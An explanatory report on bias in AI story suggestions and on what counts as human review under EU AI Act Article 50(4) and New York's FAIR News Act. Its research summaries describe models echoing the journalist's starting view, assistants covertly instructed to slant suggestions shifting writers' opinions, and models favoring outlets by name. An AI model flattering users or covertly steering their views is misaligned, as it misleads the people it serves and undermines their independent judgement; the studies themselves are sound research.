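# AI content suggestions and human approval in publishing: editorial control, bias and transparency

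## Bias in what the AI proposes

An AI system that suggests story ideas, headlines, summaries or drafts has already chosen some topics, sources and wordings over others by the time a person sees its output. Proposal bias is a systematic slant in which topics, sources or framings the system suggests or leaves out. Every shortlist omits something, so one odd list does not prove bias. A slant is a pattern over many suggestions, which makes it hard to spot for the reviewer, the person who approves or rejects what the AI suggests, because reviewers mostly take suggestions one at a time.

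Bias in AI suggestions takes four forms, illustrated here by a town council's decision to raise bus fares. Bias in selection affects whether the fare rise reaches the editor's list, and whether the accompanying material comes from the council's press office or a passengers' group. Bias in framing affects what the story is about, since the same facts can support a piece on a budget gap or one on people who can no longer get to work. Bias in style affects whose way of writing the text follows, and so who appears to have written it. The fourth form affects the writer's own opinion, since someone who works through a run of suggestions about budget discipline may finish the piece more convinced of the need for it.

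A careful reviewer can find biased framing and style in the text the AI proposes, but reading that text won't reveal a story the AI left out or a shift in the reviewer's own view.

### The omission argument

The central objection to relying on approval as a check against proposal bias runs as follows.

1. A reviewer judges the material that the system presents.
2. The system presents only material that it has retrieved and kept.
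3. So the reviewer does not judge what the system never retrieved, or retrieved and dropped.
4. A reviewer can correct a gap only by judging the missing material or by knowing of it from elsewhere.
5. Approval by itself therefore cannot correct an omission.

The omission argument applies even to careful reviewers who are free of automation bias, a separate problem in which people tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The argument depends mainly on the last clause of the fourth premise, and it is stronger the more the reviewer relies on the system for knowledge of the subject. A reporter who has covered buses for ten years will notice that the passengers' group is missing, but a junior editor with forty items to clear probably will not.

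In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) set out to examine, among other things, how far journalists depend on AI. They interviewed 16 media professionals (ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia) in editorial, technical, managerial and legal jobs at public broadcasters, commercial outlets, a state-affiliated outlet and media technology firms. The study covers two kinds of personalisation. Newsrooms adapt stories to audiences, and journalists adapt general-purpose AI tools to themselves through their choice of model, their prompts, the documents they supply and the routines they develop.

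Using AI for research shaped what journalists could find. One Chinese journalist, who used ChatGPT and Claude for background work, needed Arabic material on a foundation in the Middle East, but her tool found none. It also could not reach WeChat Official Accounts, where many Chinese companies publish announcements that appear nowhere else. On a topic she had covered before, it returned only her own earlier articles. A journalist at another Chinese outlet noticed that models' answers tended to support whatever approach the journalist had started from. A German broadcaster's journalist found that two wordings of one question produced opposing answers, each with sources from the same outlet.

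Nine of the 16 interviewees described faults in AI used for research or production, mainly treating them as problems of accuracy or craft that a better prompt or model would fix. When asked about AI that adapts news for the public, the interviewees worried instead about echo chambers and the loss of shared knowledge. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how journalists define the limits of their job. The interviewees judged their own tools by standards of professional competence, and audience-facing AI by journalism's duties to the public. In earlier research, photo editors described the risks of AI-generated images as stereotyping and bias. Yu and colleagues attribute that contrast to visibility, because bias can be seen in a generated image, whereas an omission from AI research leaves no trace in the output.

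The researchers also tested where AI systems lose information. On 31 October 2026 they put four research questions to GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3, all with web access. One question was about a groundwater permit covered in a free online article by the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV. Without the article's address, GPT-6 and Claude reported that they could not find the figures, and Gemini wrongly answered that the permit allowed 450,000 cubic metres a year until 2040. When the researchers supplied the address, all three gave the correct figures, 1.3 million cubic metres and 2042. In another test, the systems found a Chinese study of the June 2023 heat waves but left out the estimate the question asked for. A supplementary table put excess deaths at 1,308, compared with 1,036 in the main analysis. The other two questions were about posts on Facebook and WeChat, and in five of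 six responses the system reported that it could not open the page.

These tests support the argument, though in the groundwater case two of the three systems reported the gap, so a reviewer would have known to look further. A system can report a gap when a question has a definite answer, but a request for story angles on water use has none, and a system that lacked the CORRECTIV investigation would give no sign that anything was missing. The groundwater case also confirms the fourth premise, because a journalist who already knew of the article could correct the omission by pasting in a link. Yu and colleagues use the four cases to illustrate how exclusion happens and do not measure how often it does.

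### How language models choose among news stories

Evidence suggests that models that select news omit stories unevenly. This does more harm than random omission, whose gaps would even out over time. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models from six providers. In the controlled part of the study, they gave a model two stories with the same meaning, attached the names of different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged by content alone would split its choices evenly, but several models repeatedly chose the same outlets, and the larger ones did so more strongly than the smaller ones.

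Khan and colleagues then moved to real articles, taking 3,855 events from AllSides.com, a news aggregator that sets reports from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. For each event, a model received the three articles and had to choose one. The researchers ran the experiment under six conditions. They removed the outlets' names in one, showed them in another, and in a third showed them and told the model not to favor any source. In the other three they swapped the names, so that a right-leaning article might carry a left-leaning outlet's label.

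Showing or swapping the outlets' names substantially changed the selections. Right-leaning articles were selected more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent political preference in such systems is therefore a preference for particular outlets, though a right-leaning outlet that drops off the list is excluded either way. The instruction to be unbiased had little effect and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist choices. Telling a model what to prefer worked better. In a separate test on Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to put price first raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48.4 to 70 percent. An editor may therefore get better results from "prefer stories with a named local source" than from "do not be biased".

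Khan and colleagues take no position on whether it is bad for models to prefer some outlets over others. An outlet's record is a fair reason to trust it, and human editors rely on it too. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small, and AI companies have since released far more capable ones. But larger models in the test had stronger preferences, so there is no good reason to assume that newer and larger models lack them. The origin of the preferences is also unclear. The researchers checked whether models favored outlets whose names often appear beside the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text, but how often the names appeared there did not explain the rankings.

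### The reply from wire copy

One reply to the omission argument is that editors have long chosen from material that others had already selected. A foreign editor in the age of print saw what a wire agency sent, and the agency's correspondents had already left out most of the day's events. Features editors choose among pitches from freelancers who have discarded their other ideas. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on authority in AI-mediated journalism, describes gatekeeping as the selecting, ordering and framing of information at five levels: the individual, the routine, the organisation, the institution and the wider social system. On that account, no editor ever controlled the whole selection. If upstream selection defeats editorial control, then no editor of wire copy ever had any, which is absurd.

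The reply answers anyone who thinks an editor must have seen everything, but the omission argument concludes only that approval cannot repair what upstream selection left out. Approving wire copy did not repair the agency's omissions either. Newsrooms dealt with those by taking a second agency, keeping their own correspondents, or calling the desk to ask. The important question is whether those remedies still work when a language model does the selecting.

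An editor who runs a second model to catch the first one's omissions may get the same omissions twice. Where the models in Khan and colleagues' tests had strong preferences among outlets, their rankings correlated strongly with one another, perhaps because companies train them on much the same web text. Asking a model about its preferences is also less useful than asking a freelancer, who knows what she left out even if she misleads the editor about it. Khan and colleagues compared the ranking each model gave when asked directly about outlets with the ranking its choices implied, and the agreement varied widely from model to model.

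When an AI tool combines several sources into one written answer, the editor can't see what it left out. Search engines have also ranked and buried results for decades, but an editor can still scroll down to the low-ranked ones. The Chinese journalist in Yu and colleagues' study used to type queries into Google one by one and get scattered results. Now the tool gives her a "preliminary understanding of the story", and she applies her own judgment from there.

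None of this shows that AI leaves out more than people do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no comparison with ordinary searching. A German editor told them that journalists routinely ring the same few experts, which limits diversity of perspective, and that she saw AI as a way to find others. A newsroom with narrow habits might well get a wider range of sources from a model than from its own contacts book. Whether AI selection is narrower than human selection remains an open question and probably depends on the newsroom. Either way, there is a case for treating approval as weak evidence of completeness.

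### Headlines, and many versions of one approved report

Framing can bias a suggestion both when a model reads a story and when it writes one. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines reading. In four Chinese models, the framing of a news headline changed the model's judgments of how misleading and how severe the item was. Giving the model the article as well as the headline reduced the bias in its severity judgments by 54 to 80 percent. If a system sorts stories by their headlines alone, the people who write the headlines can therefore influence the ranking.

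*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which language models rewrote liberal news headlines to make them more acceptable to conservative readers. Substantive reframing made conservatives rate the headlines as more trustworthy and complete, and made them more willing to engage with them, without putting liberals off. Changes to surface language were not enough. A model's choice of frame therefore affects how readers receive a story, in this case in a way many editors would welcome. When the researchers had six models simulate the participants, the models overestimated the effect and predicted that it would be strongest among people who identify closely with their political group, a pattern that did not appear in actual readers' responses. Models' predictions of how readers will respond to their headlines are therefore a poor guide for editors.

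Framing is also hard to separate from the kinds of change that journalists are happy to delegate. Most of Yu and colleagues' interviewees would let AI alter a story's form (its length, language, format and tone) but wanted to control its meaning themselves. A producer at a public broadcaster showed how a small change in wording can affect meaning. Changing the neutral statement that people "opened their shops again" to say that they "could open" them again hints that something had been stopping them.

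The difficulty grows when an editor approves one report and AI then produces many versions of it for different readers. Yu and colleagues tested this with 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China. Four models adapted each article for five audiences, including social media users aged 16 to 24, radio listeners over 65 and readers with intermediate language skills. Each model made every adaptation twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an explicit instruction to change only the form and keep facts, attributions and degrees of certainty, which produced 480 versions. A researcher had marked two to four pieces of information in each article as essential to understanding it, 31 in all, and a journalist had checked the selection. A language model trained to judge whether one text implies another then tested which of these pieces each version kept.

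No omission changed an article's main idea, but the versions kept only about three quarters of the essential information, from 70.8 percent for the weakest model to 80.3 percent for the strongest. Telling the models to preserve meaning improved retention by 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

Different audiences also lost different things. To measure this, the researchers compared the set of essential facts in one version, K_A, with the set in another, K_B, by the Jaccard distance:

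D(A, B) = 1 − |K_A ∩ K_B| / |K_A ∪ K_B|

The distance between two versions of an article is the number of essential facts that only one version keeps, divided by the number that at least one keeps. It is 0 if both keep the same facts and 1 if they have none in common. If an article has four essential facts, and the version for young readers keeps the first three while the version for older listeners keeps the last three, two of the four facts appear in only one version and the distance is 0.5. The average distance in the study ranged from 0.212 to 0.292, depending on the model. For a German report on turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, the version for young readers gave the policy's aims but left out that safety requirements would stay in force, which the version for intermediate readers included.

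Some of the loss comes from shortening the articles. The German and English versions had a target of 120 to 180 words, and human editors in the study did not cut the same articles to that length, so it cannot show that people would have kept more. It does show that approval of the original does not carry over to the versions. A manager at a German broadcaster foresaw "a thousand versions", more than any newsroom will read.

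### Assistants with an opinion

Besides bias in the text, researchers have studied whether suggestions change the person who reads them. This work began in earnest with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of the participants wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

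People whose AI assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without the assistant's help and took 11.5 percent entirely from its suggestions, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the group with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. This shift in stated opinion was much smaller than the shift in the writing (effect sizes of about 0.2 and 0.5). Few participants noticed the slant; 10 percent of those who shared the assistant's view found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those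 who did not share it.

In 2025, research on this question moved from autocomplete to search. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports what its authors believe is the first experiment on AI summaries placed above search results, and finds that the summaries did influence users' attitudes. They suggest that a summary may anchor later judgments because it often comes first on the page. A journalist who begins a story by reading one is in much the same position as the participants.

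*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, *Science Advances*, March 2026) is the largest follow-up, with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an assistant whose suggestions supported it. The attitudes of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of the control group. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group, which read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

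The weakest point of the 2023 study was that it did not measure opinions before the task. For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did explaining it to others afterwards. Dolan notes that the work measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the change lasts.

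*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of what happens while people write. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on screen, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Interviewees said that a suggestion appeared whenever they paused to think, and that they then asked themselves whether they agreed with it instead of what they thought about the subject. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Others rejected a suggestion but then wrote a rebuttal of it, so it still set their topic. Nearly all felt in control because they could delete anything.

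The logs are consistent with the interviews. When participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic would appear in their essay were 3.97 times as high. At that ratio, a topic that would otherwise appear in 20 essays out of 100, odds of one to four, would appear in about 50. For text that participants typed themselves, the factor was 1.65. Bhat and colleagues caution that the analysis is not strictly causal. They explain the pattern with the same omission argument, applied to a single paragraph. Although writers took only ideas they agreed with, they could consider only the ideas they saw.

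These experiments have limited implications for editors, for two reasons. First, the participants were paid volunteers writing a short essay, while an editor reviewing a finished draft or a list of ideas does less of the composing. The weaker effect of the plain list suggests that reading suggestions influences people less than writing with them. Second, the researchers built in the slant deliberately. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, a co-author of the studies, has called deliberate bias in AI products "a very plausible scenario", as Scientific American reported, but most newsrooms do not use an assistant instructed to take a side on an issue such as fracking.

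### Whose style, and how much sameness

Assistants without such instructions also have a slant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph on the same question from the writer's rating, bullet points or full text, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

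The writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. But the AI text made them seem more confident to readers (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (4.5), more optimistic (9.6) and less angry (3.7). It also raised the odds that readers put the writer in a higher bracket of education (by a factor of 5.3) or income (4.4), and that they took the writer for a native speaker of English (4.1). The AI's wording follows the style that British readers associate with educated, well-off native speakers.

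AI assistance also makes writers sound alike. On 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated, the AI-assisted paragraphs resembled one another more than the human ones did, partly because the models changed weak or hesitant writing most. With assistance, writers who had seemed unconfident were rated 18.3 points more confident, compared with 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. A publication that runs contributors' drafts through an assistant will therefore lose some of its hesitant voices, and readers may mistake this similarity for agreement.

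Changing supplier would not help much, since no two of the three models pushed the same rating significantly in opposite directions. The average distortion was smaller when the writer supplied more: 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to improve and 4.8 when it had one to rewrite. Röttger and colleagues also told the models to preserve the writer's position, but this made no significant difference to the added extremity. Generating several paragraphs and picking the one closest to the writer's own stance roughly halved the added extremity, but writers liked the results less. The study covers political opinions written by members of the public who had nothing at stake, and a professional editor may well cut more. Its models date from mid-2025.

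AI suggestions can also make the content of people's writing more alike. When Bhat and colleagues mapped the sentences from the 2023 experiment by meaning, those from people who wrote alone spread across the whole map, while those from people with an assistant clustered on one side or the other, depending on the assistant's slant. These assistants were designed to be opinionated, so the finding is weaker evidence about ordinary tools than the work on style is. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that many people using one biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy.

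### Three stories out of two hundred

Overnight, an AI system at a regional paper goes through 200 stories from the paper's feeds and proposes ten, each with a one-line summary. In the morning, an editor picks three, and they run. The paper will record that a person chose every story, which is true in a sense.

| Decision | Who made it | What the editor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which feeds supply the 200 stories | Whoever set up the system | The list of feeds, if the paper keeps one |
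| Dropping 190 stories | The AI system, under its instructions | Nothing, unless the system displays the rest |
| The order and the summaries of the ten | The AI system | The original stories, by opening them |
| Taking three and dropping seven | The editor | All ten |

The system made 190 of the 197 rejections. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three stories from 200, but only 120 ways to choose three from ten, so the list removed all but about one in 11,000 of the possible selections before the editor chose. The editor's share is larger when measured as in information theory, by how many times a choice halves the possibilities. Getting from 1,313,400 combinations to one takes about 20.3 halvings, of which the list accounts for 13.4 and the editor for 6.9, or roughly a third.

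The editor can play a larger part in the selection. If she wrote the system's criteria, she is partly responsible for excluding the 190 stories, though the experiments with outlet names suggest that a model also applies preferences nobody wrote down. She can open the originals to judge the stories themselves rather than their summaries. Of these steps, only adding an eleventh story from her own notebook repairs an omission.

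An editor will find it harder to tell whether the AI's list of ten stories is slanted. Suppose 20 of the 200 stories available came from villages outside the main town, and none made the list. Ten stories chosen at random from the 200 would include no village story about 34 percent of the time, so one such list is weak evidence of bias. Five such lists in a row, with the same mix of stories each day, would happen by chance about once in 220 tries, which would be good reason to have someone check the prompt and the retrieval settings. The editor can make that comparison only if the newspaper has kept the lists and knows how many village stories were in the pool each morning.

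## When a human check counts as editorial control

An editor who has picked three stories from an AI system's list still has to approve the text of each one. The approval gate is the point in a pipeline where a person must approve content before it can continue. The editor can spend half an hour checking a text or two seconds scrolling through it before approving it, and the publication's records may look the same either way.

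Human review means that a competent person deliberately examines the substance of a text, including checking its facts. Editorial control means that someone has, and uses in practice, the authority to approve, alter or reject a text because of its substance. Either can exist without the other. A transport economist who checks an AI draft on bus fares has reviewed it, even if she cannot stop the newspaper from printing it. The newspaper's editor can stop or rewrite the draft without knowing much about fares.

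These checks are easy to confuse with several others that happen at the same point in a pipeline. Suppose an AI draft reports that a council has raised the bus fare from £2.00 to £2.50, "a rise of 20 percent", and quotes a passengers' group. The rise is 25 percent, and the quotation is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as true.

A copy-editor who works only on the language will fix the grammar but leave the errors in the percentage and the quotation. A formal sign-off is the click that the publishing system requires before a page goes live. It may follow a careful reading, but it doesn't show that one took place. Under a bare veto, the story runs at a set time unless someone objects, so an editor who hasn't seen it has in effect approved it. A checker model is a second AI model that tests the first one's output before a person sees it. It would probably catch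 the error in the percentage and might catch the one in the quotation. It may well do better than a tired editor, but no person has exercised any judgement, and someone may still have to ring the passengers' group to ask what it said.

### The exception in Article 50(4)

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed legal test of the difference. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose this use. Apart from a law enforcement exception, they are exempt only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Act does not require human review, so a publisher may lawfully run AI text that nobody has read, provided it says on the page that AI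 produced it.

The Act does not define "human review" or "editorial control". The European Commission defined both in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. The Commission interprets the rule broadly, as covering text that a fairly large number of unrelated readers can reach, with or without a paywall, if the text conveys knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that merits public debate. Its examples include an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council, passages on a lifestyle website comparing diets for a disease, a listed company's reports to investors and a weather institute's storm warnings on social media. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions or a chatbot's news summary that only the person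 who asked for it can see. Many of the publishers it covers have never employed an editor. Some are outside the EU, because the rule also binds foreign organisations that foresee readers there.

Paragraph 133 of the guidelines makes the two conditions cumulative, so a careful review is not enough if nobody holds editorial responsibility. Paragraph 134 describes human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with knowledge and professional judgement in its subject, such as academic peer reviewers, and sets fact-checking as the minimum. It describes editorial control as something that a responsible editorial entity, for example an editor-in-chief, exercises in practice, with authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Paragraph 135 lists what fails:

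- superficial or purely formal checks, such as correcting spelling and grammar
- an editorial policy that merely exists
- automated review
- cursory approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance

Because Article 50(4) joins human review and editorial control with "or", either is enough. This gives publishers less room than it seems to, since the exclusions in paragraph 135 apply to both. A text that nobody has read properly does not qualify, even if an editor-in-chief approved it. The guidelines are less clear on whether editorial control requires fact-checking. Their definition of human review makes it a minimum requirement, but their definition of editorial control only lists it among the grounds for a decision. The law firm Orrick (2026) treats it as a minimum for editorial control too in *EU AI Act*, a table comparing the legal texts, and this is the safer assumption for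 a publisher.

These definitions also settle some cases that the Commission does not discuss. An editor who reads closely but can only stop a story, never change it, lacks editorial control, which includes the power to alter a text. If she knows the subject and checks the facts, her work could still count as human review, which requires no authority over publication. Oddly, if the transport economist reports that the 20 percent figure is wrong and the paper prints it anyway, the text has, on a literal reading, undergone human review, because the Commission's definition does not require anyone to act on what the reviewer finds. The publisher would still be responsible for the error but would not have to label the text.

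### Cases that pass and cases that fail

Five of the Commission's examples meet the test:

- a newspaper article that AI has altered, or an AI summary of one, under the control of the paper's editor-in-chief
- an academic blog post, altered by AI, that has been through internal peer review at the research centre that runs the blog
- an AI-generated public safety warning that a public official approves before it goes out
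- a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report, reviewed by professionals in a relevant function such as compliance
- an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, where a person has reviewed the translation

Three of the examples do not involve enough human review to count as editorial control. One is a website that posts AI articles on EU policy without deliberate review. Another is a set of articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor does a superficial grammar check. The last is a self-published AI book on climate change, sold online, that no competent person has reviewed.

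The example with two AI systems will affect the most newsrooms, because it describes a common way of saving time. The checker model's work does not count towards the exception, however good the model is, and the person who reviews the text afterwards must still examine the substance. The rule is defensible if it is meant to tell readers when no person has vouched for a text. It is harder to defend as a rule about accuracy, because a publisher with an excellent checker model must label its text while one with a mediocre human fact-checker need not.

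Most of the examples are easy to judge, but cases that fall between them are hard. An editor might read a whole draft attentively, find it plausible and verify two of its eleven factual claims. She has engaged with the substance and checked some facts, but the Commission does not specify how many facts a reviewer must check, or whether following the links the AI supplied is enough. The safety warning example does not resolve this, because it mentions the official's approval but not what the official examined. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concludes that the check must be more than "a quick once-over", but the guidelines do not give a more exact standard.

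### Changes after sign-off

Under paragraph 136, a publisher that uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after editorial sign-off must treat the result as AI-generated. Any substantive AI intervention at that stage voids the exception.

Suppose the editor corrects and approves the bus fare report, and the newspaper's website then uses AI to add a three-line summary, cut a short version for the app and translate the report into Polish. The newspaper must label each of these or have someone review it, even though the original report was sound. This rule fits Yu and colleagues' finding that AI adaptations of published articles lose essential information. It also makes mass personalisation laborious, since a newsroom that wants a thousand unlabelled versions of a report would need a thousand reviews.

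The Commission does not say which late changes are substantive, but it makes a similar distinction for AI companies, which must put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. According to Orrick's summary of that part of the guidelines, correcting grammar, spelling and formatting is standard editing, while summarising and translating are not. By that standard, an AI tool that corrects a comma after sign-off does not make a substantive change. A new headline is more doubtful, because even a short one can change what readers think the story is about, so a cautious publisher would have someone approve it as well.

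### Penalties, and what the Code of Practice adds

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A publisher could argue in court that "human review" demands less than the Commission thinks. In the meantime, national authorities can consult the guidelines when deciding whether a missing label breaks the law. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

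Publishers who want more certainty can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. Signing is voluntary and gives publishers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though it is not conclusive proof. The Code's fourth commitment treats media companies differently from other organisations.

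Media companies that work under editorial standards and media regulation, including self-regulation, may rely on the exception by applying their existing review procedures. All other signatories, such as a bank with a blog on interest rates, must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must name the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and outline the procedures and staff that make the review adequate. Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. They do not have to document individual reviews, but they may record what a review involved or what the AI did.

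It makes sense to treat media companies more lightly, since they have procedures and a bank's marketing department may not. But those procedures assume that a person has researched the story. A reporter who files a story has already spoken to sources and read documents, so the editor's lighter reading is a second human check. When a model writes the draft, that reading is the first human check and often the only one. A newspaper that keeps its procedures unchanged could therefore do less human checking than before. The Commission says that an editorial policy alone is not enough, which suggests that such a newspaper would fail the test, but it also says that media companies may rely on their existing processes, which suggests the opposite.

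The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. Its updated list has 192 names for the part that covers published text. The list includes few news outlets, among them the Lithuanian sites Delfi and 15min. Organisations that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warns that authorities are likely to want more detail from them. Reed Smith considers signing the Code and then failing to comply with it worse than not signing.

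### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers encountered the same problem when studying autonomous weapons. Militaries have often required only that an operator be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper on automated driving, reports that critics found this requirement too loose because operators have little time and incomplete information and are prone to automation bias. An editor who has to clear forty AI drafts before noon is in a similar position, though the stakes are much lower.

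*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, based on "guidance control", an idea from the debate on free will. The tracking condition is that a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The tracing condition is that its behaviour must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Both conditions are quoted here from *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians that cites the paper.

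*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes tracking from causal control. A controller may be able to start and stop a system whose behaviour does not vary with the controller's reasons. At an approval gate the editor has complete causal control, because nothing is published without her click. Tracking depends on what she would have done with a different draft. If she would have approved the version with the 20 percent error as readily as the correct one, publication does not track the reasons for and against publishing.

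An editor can therefore meet the requirement to use her authority in practice without changing any drafts. If she approves a hundred sound drafts untouched, she has been in control throughout, provided that she would have stopped an unsound one. But an editor who rewrites the opening of every draft may still have no control over the drafts' accuracy.

Tracing corresponds roughly to the Commission's demand for competence. In a newsroom, it would require someone who understands what the model tends to get wrong and accepts responsibility for the consequences. A trainee told to approve suggestions when the queue gets long does not meet this requirement.

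The philosophical and legal tests can give different results because the philosophers assess a whole system, including its design, while Article 50(4) concerns a single text. Meteorologists who set the thresholds and test the wording for an automated storm-warning service may have meaningful control over warnings they never see, but the service must still label any AI-generated warning that no person has examined. An editor who fact-checks every line of three stories from an AI's shortlist can satisfy Article 50(4) even though she never saw the 190 stories that the system dropped. Her paper's coverage would not track the reasons she might have had for running one of the dropped stories.

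The European Media Freedom Act goes further, defining editorial responsibility partly as effective control over the selection of what a service publishes. The Commission wants authorities to keep this law in mind when they apply Article 50(4) of the AI Act, but it does not apply the definition to AI systems that propose stories.

There are good reasons for the law to be cruder than the philosophy. Tracking comes in degrees, but a publisher has to know whether to label a page. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes meaningful human control as still relatively vague and contested in law. It also notes that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. A rule that requires a person to attend to each text at least limits the pace.

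### New York's bill

The EU accepts human review in place of a label, whereas New York's legislature considered requiring both. As introduced in July 2025, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) required news media to label content substantially created by generative AI. It also required them to have any content that AI had created in whole or in material part reviewed by a human worker with authority to approve, deny or modify it. The bill did not require the worker to know the subject, check facts or engage with the substance, so a quick look by an authorised person would have satisfied its wording. It was stricter than the EU rule in making review mandatory, but the review itself could have been much weaker.

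Legislators removed the review requirement. The New York State Senate's final text keeps only the duty to label, with civil penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The bill passed 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly (The Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, 2026). The New York State Broadcasters Association opposes the bill even without the removed provisions, which its *NY Legislative Update* says would have had "a significant negative impact on newsroom operations".

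New York's final bill does include an indirect test of human involvement, since content eligible for copyright registration needs no label. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) notes that, under federal guidance, a work containing AI-generated material can qualify if it reflects enough human authorship, which the authorities decide case by case. New York's exemption would therefore depend on human authorship, while the EU's depends on human checking. The table compares the likely results for a news report on a matter of public interest, assuming that someone holds editorial responsibility.

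| What happened to the text | EU, Article 50(4) | New York's final bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft; nobody reads it | Label | Label |
| AI draft; an expert checks every fact and changes nothing | No label | Probably a label, since checking is not authorship |
| AI draft; a reporter rewrites most of it but checks no facts | Probably a label | Probably no label |
| Human-written report; AI translates it and nobody checks the translation | Label | Unclear |

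The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul when R Street published its criticism on 1 October, and she has until 31 December to sign or veto it. She has signed a law requiring labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements, but on 20 November she vetoed another bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She called its approach "inflexible" and raised constitutional concerns. The constitutional objection to the FAIR News Act may well be stronger, because American courts protect editorial speech more than commercial speech. If she signs it, New York will have a rule on labels but none on human review. According to R Street, no other state has a statute on how newsrooms may use AI.

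Supporters of an outside rule include Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA. He argues in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. This fairly describes most promises of human review outside the EU.

### What a regulator can see from outside

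A regulator who sees only the published page can't tell a careful review that changed nothing from no review at all, and a publisher that wants to avoid a label has a reason to claim the review took place. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, raised a related doubt about the New York bill, telling the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that it was "probably impossible" for a government regulator to work out how much AI went into each piece. Judging how much thought a reviewer gave the piece is even harder. The EU's Code adds to the difficulty because it doesn't require signatories to document individual reviews. Enforcement also runs through the EU's system for checking that products comply with the law, so the officials who judge an editor's work may have no background in publishing.

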